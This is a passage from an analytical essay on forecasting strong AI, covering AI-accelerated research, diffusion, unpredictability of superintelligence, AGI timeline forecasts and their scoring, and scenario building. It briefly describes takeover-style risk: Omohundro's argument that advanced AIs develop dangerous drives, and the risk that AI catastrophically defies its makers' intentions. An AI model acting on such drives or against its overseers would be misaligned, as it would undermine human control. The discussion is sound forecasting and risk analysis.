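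The feedback loop has changed level of uncertainty more than any other part of the prospect since 2020. People could then describe the loop, as the mathematician I. J. Good had done in 1965, but they had almost nothing to measure. The most influential forecasting model of 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of the brain's. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended that approach by modelling the loop explicitly. His results depended heavily on an assumption about how quickly AI could replace researchers, which placed the loop at the level of scenario uncertainty. Anthropic's records show why he could not simply measure the effect, since the amount of code that each of its engineers added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024.

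By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR of the effect on progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. There is therefore an estimate, with an acknowledged margin of error, of how much AI is speeding up AI research now, at least for one company in one year, but what happens next can still only be described through scenarios.

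Salvaggio is sceptical of the estimate. Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons for caution, though they do not show that the estimate is too high. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that it understates how much research work has accelerated, because AI does not directly provide a company with more chips or data. A simple formula illustrates the argument. Suppose that progress depends equally on research work *R* and computing *C*:

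rate of progress ∝ √(*R* × *C*)

A company would need four times as much research work to double its rate of progress without more computing. But the same formula supports those who expect bottlenecks, since a hundredfold increase in research work would make progress only ten times faster. Linch's argument therefore makes AI's present contribution look larger and an explosive takeoff less likely, unless AI also speeds up the supply of chips or reduces the need for them.

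Direct tests of AI as a researcher have given mixed results. Anthropic had AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

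Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with much worse results. They asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each test covers a single problem, so neither is a sound basis for estimating a general rate.

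Researchers' own reports are weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that the company's newest model let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed.

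People also still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. To test whether this was changing, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had AI models propose the next step. A second model, which could see how each session had ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving, but the test cannot show that it is better than people's overall, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong.

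### How fast would the economy absorb it?

Even a sudden advance in a laboratory could take a long time to change how people work. The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by Knight Columbia. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

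Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Hospitals that have experienced this will want long trials before they trust the next system.

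In July 2026, Narayanan reported in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the accuracy of AI agents had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, the company has to check all its work. The benchmarks his team examined did not distinguish between these cases.

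He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was tasks such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and left the other two-thirds unchanged, an engineer would produce 1.5 times as much (1/(1 − 1/3)). Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Either they greatly overestimated the gain or AI was helping with much more than code, at least in an AI laboratory.

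People who expect rapid diffusion reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electric motors, could help with its own adoption by learning how a business works and fixing whatever delays its use. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to adopt it.

But fixing one delay may simply expose the next. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, an Anthropic model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic, the speed at which people could repair them then became the limit on cyber defence.

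Economic statistics do not settle the argument, because both sides expect small effects at first. Researchers found that AI had minimal effects on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. That could mean AI is diffusing slowly, or that companies are still making the investments that will pay off later. Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will resolve this disagreement gradually, since the answer may depend on systems far more capable than today's. Some of the uncertainty is also ontological. For example, how quickly hospitals adopt AI depends partly on laws that nobody has written yet, and research cannot reveal what they will contain.

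### Can anyone predict a system more capable than its makers?

Some writers think prediction must fail completely at a certain point. In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had once set their grandest inventions millions of years in the future. He said that when they extrapolated carefully, they now met "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own.

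Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of a related claim. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

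This argument rules out only a person who can predict every decision, unaided and at the machine's own speed. A beginner can predict that a chess program will play an obvious checkmate. If a machine is superior only because it is fast, a person with a year to consider each decision might make the same ones. An engineer could also predict what the system will do by running an exact copy on the same inputs, without becoming any more intelligent.

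Yampolskiy's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He says that people cannot *precisely and consistently* predict a superintelligence's specific actions, but he accepts that they may do better than chance and may be able to predict outcomes. For example, Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves the chess computer would make, but they knew it would try to win.

Chess ratings show how the two kinds of prediction can move in opposite directions. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

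*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected share of 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. If the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. As the gap in strength grows, the moves usually become harder to guess and the result becomes easier to predict. Some writers on AI use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being confident of the result but unsure of the moves.

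Chess is an easy case, though, because the goal is known, the rules never change, and the odds can be estimated from records of huge numbers of games. People might not know the goal of a very capable system acting in the world, and the system might discover options that nobody had considered. Someone in the tenth century who correctly guessed the aims of a modern army would still not have foreseen aircraft.

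Bostrom, replying to Vinge, thought that some predictions could still be made. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to act in economically rational ways. He also suggested that the world would settle into one of a fairly small number of states, depending on the values of the system's builders. This last prediction assumes that the builders can give the system the values they intend, and if they cannot, many more outcomes are possible.

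Michael Nielsen, another of Vinge's critics, proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. This is a safer approach. For example, even a superintelligence should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But such exclusions leave an enormous range of futures open.

Yampolskiy also concludes that AI can never be completely safe, which does not follow from his proof. Engineers can guarantee that a chess program will never move a pawn backwards even if they cannot predict any of its moves. He cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has a certain behaviour, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program has it. It is an open question whether anyone can produce useful proofs of this kind for a system with general intelligence.

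There is a stronger case for calling machine consciousness unpredictable. If there is a fact about whether a machine is conscious, the uncertainty is epistemic, but research may still be unable to resolve it. Walker and colleagues call such ignorance indeterminacy. Magruk's term "preposterous" is of little help here because it describes how an idea sounds to people.

### Normal technology or deep uncertainty?

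Experts also disagree about how to describe the prospect as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they consider both transformative. They think AI's economic effects are uncertain in a familiar way, because there are precedents to learn from and institutions will have decades to notice and correct mistakes. They regard superintelligence as incoherent, at least as it is usually described, because people who use AI as a tool become more capable as it improves.

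Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already near the limit of possible performance on many tasks. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. They expect the same to be true of elections, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, which forecasting tournaments can test. More tasks may lack such a limit than they expected. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster, a task on which a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The models' average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

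Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their confidence to the odds of an AI catastrophe, because they think, like Knight, that sound probabilities need either records of similar events or an exact model, and this risk has neither. They compare the risk that AI will catastrophically defy its makers' intentions to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Similarly, the true AI risk might be zero, and research might show it. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that have yet to happen.

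The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes the claims that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Both sides know the history of electricity but disagree about whether it is a good guide to AI. This is a disagreement about the model, the first item in the standard definition of deep uncertainty.

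The combined forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. This supports those who believe that good forecasters can put useful numbers on the prospect of strong AI. But in one tournament, such forecasters and AI specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. Planners have no record of past AGI forecasts to show which group to trust. Forecasting is most useful for questions that resolve soon, such as how much computing the largest training run will use next year.

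Strong AI as a whole is therefore best described as deeply uncertain, even though several parts of the question fall at lower levels of uncertainty. Most large decisions about strong AI depend on more than one part, and experts disagree about how the parts are connected. Those who expect present methods to lead to AGI by the early 2030s usually also expect AI to speed up its own development and spread rapidly through the economy. Narayanan treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically useful AGI and superintelligence as four separate matters, none of which implies another. Even if an AI designed a new drug quickly, for example, the drug would still need clinical trials lasting ten to fifteen years.

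Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this description. They expect the two camps to keep disagreeing whatever the evidence, and they recommend policies that will at least do no harm if their assumptions are wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Sarma and colleagues make a similar comparison with what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, whose members do not yet agree on what counts as evidence.

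The camps agree that a discontinuity would matter, for instance through AI that improves itself. Narayanan says his framework holds unless one occurs. People who accept the normal-technology view therefore still need to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, and AI companies hold most of the evidence.

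## Can strong AI be given a probability or a date?

Forecasters regularly give strong AI a date, and the dates published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report 2026* with the forecast "AGI 2027". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose 2028 for a system that could take over coding at an AI company. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. A panel of experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals at desk work, assuming it arrives this century.

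Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three of these forecasts and points out that Benaich's cannot be scored because he gave no definition of AGI. Benaich does normally score his own predictions. Of his ten from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The other dates refer to different events, which explains some of the spread. The rest comes from differences in how people arrived at their dates.

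### Platforms and panels

On Metaculus, volunteers enter a range of dates with probabilities and can revise their entries at any time. The platform pools the entries, giving recent ones more weight, and scores everyone when the question resolves. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system to hold up against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, show expert knowledge in many fields, and physically assemble a model car from instructions.

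In 2020 the pooled forecast on Metaculus was around 2070. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. By spring 2026 about 1,800 people had answered the question and the date was August 2032, so it had changed little over three more years of rapid progress. Forecasters may have already expected that progress, or they may think that robots are lagging behind software.

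Expert surveys and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They are probably less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest, since Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and the models, and forecasters, survey respondents and modellers all saw ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its forecasters instead of waiting for volunteers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations who answer new questions every month. The institute also surveys members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

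In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

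It is easy to misread this as an even chance by 2050. The date applies only within the 80%, so the chance is lower:

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.

The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, which is not quite the same as predicting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute had previously misreported a forecast of this type. In 2025 it announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it later corrected this because panelists had in effect estimated what share of their colleagues would describe progress as rapid. A panelist who expects 23% of the panel to say this may still think it very unlikely that a majority will.

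A median also hides how much people disagree. Murphy and colleagues split the spread of the panel's forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's forecasts

On the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance in their forecasts came from individuals' own doubts and 51% from disagreement between them. That disagreement fits the standard definition of deep uncertainty, which describes situations where experts cannot agree.

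### Models based on computing power

Another way to get a date is to estimate how much computing it would take to train strong AI and when a developer could afford that much. In her 2020 model, Cotra used the brain as a guide to make several estimates of the computing required. They ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs while a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them and arrived at about an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. Two years later she moved that date to about 2040.

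Davidson's model of the feedback loop replaced Cotra's single threshold with a gradual progression. The research group Epoch AI, which collects much of the data on training runs, has used scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. It estimated how much computing power a model would need before a judge could no longer tell long passages of its writing from a person's. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

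The results depend heavily on two inputs, as a stripped-down version shows. Let *G* be the gap between today's largest training run and the one required, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and let *g* be the factor by which computing grows each year:

years needed = *G* / log₁₀(*g*)

Fivefold growth covers about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and twofold growth about 0.3. Starting from the end of 2026, this gives:

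| Yearly growth | Gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Gap of 10 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6 years (about 2032) | 14 years (about 2041) |
| Twofold | 13 years (about 2040) | 33 years (about 2060) |

All four combinations are defensible. Fivefold annual growth is close to the recent trend, and twofold growth could follow if investors lost patience or electricity ran short. If growth fell from fivefold to twofold after four years, a gap of ten orders of magnitude would take 28 years to close instead of 14. Better algorithms would shorten the wait. If they cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, fivefold growth would be equivalent to fifteenfold growth, and the same gap would close in less than nine years.

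The gap between the computing available now and the computing strong AI would require is harder to estimate than the growth rate, because nobody can measure it before strong AI exists. Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of the computing required are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Computing would take 24 years to grow by that much if it increased fivefold each year, or 56 years if it doubled each year. The calculation also assumes that enough computing will produce strong AI, which critics of present methods deny.

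These models are still useful for finding out why people disagree. If one person calculates a date of 2032 and another 2060, they can compare inputs to see whether they differ about the brain, the chip industry or the algorithms. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test the models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested, by challenging the assumptions and checking the predictions against events.

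### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's best-known trend measures what AI can do, so it doesn't require an estimate of the brain. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time *L* is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^β)

Here *H* is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success, called its 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. Comparing one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would therefore be badly misleading.

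In 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When the expert panel answered questions about this trend in spring 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

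The panel's longer forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Over the 56 months from April 2026 to the end of 2030, that is one doubling every 23 months, about a third of the historical speed. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

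Extrapolation further ahead works the same way. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time needed to reach any target is:

months needed = *d* × log₂(target / present horizon)

It would take 5.75 doublings from the Mythos result to reach tasks that last a working month, or about 167 hours. If the length of task that an AI has an 80% chance of completing doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in late 2029. Doubling every four months would bring that forward to spring 2028.

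But nobody knows how long a task, if any, an AI would have to complete to count as strong AI. METR's tasks are software tasks with clear measures of success, and much other work is not software and has no such measures. Tasks that take people weeks are also expensive to time, so evidence is scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most. The trend is good evidence about what programmers will be able to delegate next year, but much weaker evidence about a date for AGI.

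### How good have past forecasts been?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined how well people had predicted strong AI. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. The experts' dates contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from those of predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the joke that people always predict AI for just before their own deaths.

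Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts don't do well at tasks like forecasting AI. Expert judgement tends to be good where people soon find out whether they were right, but somebody who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out.

The habit of predicting strong AI 15 to 25 years ahead may have survived. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a midpoint of 2047, and the expert panel of 2026 had a median of 2050, both 24 years ahead. This suggests that 24 years may partly be a conventional way of saying "not soon", but it doesn't prove that either date is wrong. A forecast of "in twenty years" that is repeated every year will eventually be right once, and Armstrong and Sotala could not check the many dates that still lay in the future.

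Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) followed up with five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, expected quick progress and were badly wrong. Yet they were the leading experts, so they were the most reasonable people to believe at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whose hostility annoyed AI researchers, was much more accurate about the limits of the field's early methods.

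Volunteers who checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues extracted testable claims even from Searle's Chinese room argument, mainly criticisms of the AI work of his time. The fifth case was Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs would develop certain dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues thought it worked better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

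They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models are more reliable than unaided judgement. They also proposed testing a model that merely extends a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test. The economist Robin Hanson's attempt to date the next great transformation from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, does badly, because Europe might have had less coal and industrialised much later. The recent growth in computing for AI probably falls in between, since it depends partly on Moore's law and partly on a few companies' decisions to spend more.

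Disagreement about AI risk can persist even after forecasters have heard one another's arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. They first forecast alone and then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

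The answers to some of the tournament's shorter-range questions are now known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Because both groups made the same kind of error, this result doesn't show which of them to trust about 2100.

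More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The table combines some of his figures with the panel's:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
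| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. By his account, AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in 2025.

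Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge. Many of the misses came from an acceleration in 2024 that forecasters did not expect to last, so these misses are closer to one mistake than to several. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The record therefore supports moving forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but gives much less reason to do the same for its effects on the economy.

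### A milestone that forecasters can score

One long-range forecast can already be checked, sooner than almost anyone expected. In August and September 2025 the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

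LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of them. Others with low forecasts pointed to the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or argued that school olympiad problems are a poor guide to problems that can take up whole careers.

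*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 8 September 2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs had accepted it.

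Forecasters commonly use the Brier score to measure accuracy. For a single yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An expert who gave 81% for 2040 scores (0.81 − 1)², or about 0.04, and one who gave 30% scores 0.49. The median expert's 60% scores 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of the panel therefore scored about 0.04 or lower, and the most pessimistic quarter scored 0.49 or higher.

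These scores are technically provisional. Under the panel's rules, the question resolves on credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. If people and AI worked together, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. That could be contentious for Navier–Stokes. *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), from the European Mathematical Society's leaders, notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and that it follows a strategy close to one that three mathematicians had suggested.

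The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a "formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance. The institute also expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Under its prize rules, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the proof. These requirements hardly affect the forecast for 2040, because even the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier, took only about seven years from publication to prize.

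For 2027, both the forecast and its score depend on how the question's rules are read. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% because he read the question as requiring the Clay institute's formal approval, which meant a solution had to be published by the end of 2025. On that reading, his forecast will probably score 0.0004, which is almost perfect. If a verified proof is enough, it scores 0.96, which is almost as bad as possible. Mayland had given 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, so his 2% mainly reflected the Clay institute's procedures rather than his opinion of AI.

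Even for 2040, a single result says little about who the better forecasters are. A perfectly calibrated person who says 30% on many occasions will see the event happen on 30% of them, and will score 0.49 each time. Suppose that someone began by trusting the 81% and 30% forecasters equally. By Bayes' theorem, the proof should raise that person's trust in the more optimistic one from 50% to 73%:

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73

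That is a real change, but far from proof, and the set of questions that can be scored so soon is also biased. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so pessimists who are right can't be scored as right until 2040. Anyone who scores long-range AI forecasts in 2026 will therefore see a sample that favours optimists.

The timing of the result is stronger evidence than the result itself. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove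 the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, forecasters still expected it to be solved in 2035.

These groups were all wrong in the same direction, by years or decades. But their forecasts were about mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train AI on whether it got them right. When Alpöge announced the proof, the best reported system still completed only about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Moving the date of AGI forward as far as the date for the Riemann hypothesis would mean assuming that other work resembles mathematics, and much of it does not.

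### What is a number worth?

People who favour numerical forecasts can point out that the numbers made these mistakes visible. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and he now calls that "woefully off". A forecaster who had written only that AI might transform mathematics in the coming decades would have had no error to correct. By the end of 2025 Todd had also noticed that he kept expecting progress to fall back to its older, slower trend. He stopped assuming this and reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

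Putting numbers on forecasts can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter for a particular decision. Suppose a ministry would prepare for AGI if the chance of it by 2040 were at least 10%. The expert panel's answers imply a chance of about 20%, and the Metaculus users' median of 2032 implies a chance above 50%. The ministry should prepare either way, even though the two forecasts define AGI differently and their median dates are almost two decades apart.

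Sceptics reply that a single probability can misrepresent what a divided group believes. Suppose half of a panel thinks present methods will lead to AGI by 2040 and gives a probability of 90%, while the other half thinks they will not and gives 10%. The average is 50%, which no one on the panel believes. It is also a poor basis for planning, because evidence about present methods could soon move it close to either extreme.

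Sarma and colleagues add that officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that probability. Sarma and colleagues would prefer conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI would move if governments restricted the supply of chips. A published date can also influence the investors and officials who determine whether it comes true.

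More skilled forecasters may not remove these difficulties. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. This begins to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than people, though equalling people would not refute it. Alexander considers it unknown how well this success carries over to less ordinary questions, among which he lists conditional questions first. Questions about AGI are less ordinary still, and AI forecasters have no more resolved AGI forecasts to learn from than people do.

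A probability is useful for a well-defined milestone expected within a few years, because people can score the forecast and learn from its errors. Recent errors suggest that planners should treat most such forecasts of AI's abilities as somewhat too slow. A date for AGI is much less useful. It depends on how AGI is defined, on how far current systems fall short of it, which nobody can measure, and on decisions that companies have not yet made, so giving a specific year is false precision. Forecast dates can still loosely limit what is reasonable to believe. Those made in 2026 do not justify certainty either that AGI will arrive in 2027 or that it will not arrive before 2040.

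## How are scenarios of strong AI built, and do they mislead?

A planner who relies on a single published date for AGI will probably prepare for the wrong future. Scenario builders instead describe several futures, usually without ranking them. Herman Kahn wrote his scenarios directly, but many later builders first work through a procedure that shows others which futures they considered and which they discarded. The procedure still depends on the builders' judgement, but it lets others criticise that judgement.

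### From a question to a handful of stories

Scenario builders begin by choosing a specific question and a year, such as "How might AI change British schools by 2035?", so that they can decide what to leave out. They then list the forces that could affect the answer, such as the price of computing, the law on pupils' data and the supply of teachers. Forces that will probably develop in much the same way whatever else happens go into the background of every scenario. Those that matter most and are hardest to predict are called critical uncertainties.

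Suppose an education ministry settles on five of them and gives each three settings:

- The best AI teaches worse than an average teacher, about as well, or better.
- One or two companies control the best systems, several compete, or anyone can download them.
- AI makes serious mistakes often, occasionally, or almost never.
- Few schools use AI in lessons, about half do, or nearly all do.
- Most parents oppose it, are divided, or welcome it.

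The number of possible futures is then:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁵ = 243

Because 243 accounts are too many for a minister to read, the ministry has to reduce them. A common technique, general morphological analysis, compares settings two at a time to find those that cannot go together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair allows nine combinations of settings, so the ministry has 90 judgements to make. If it decides that an AI that often makes serious mistakes could not come to be used by nearly all schools, it can strike out 27 futures at once, because the other three uncertainties have 3³ = 27 combinations of settings.

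Checking pairs of settings can miss a contradiction among three settings that are compatible two at a time. It also tends to leave far too many futures to describe, so the scenario builders pick a handful that differ in ways that matter to the decision and write an account of how the world gets from the present to each one. Five accounts cover only 2% of the 243 futures, though up to 50 of the others differ from one of the five in a single setting.

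### Five futures chosen by vote

The British civil service followed this procedure in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which it prepared quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it identified 27 sources of uncertainty and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each had two extreme settings, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office discarded the implausible and incoherent ones until 13 were left, and experts voted to choose the final five:

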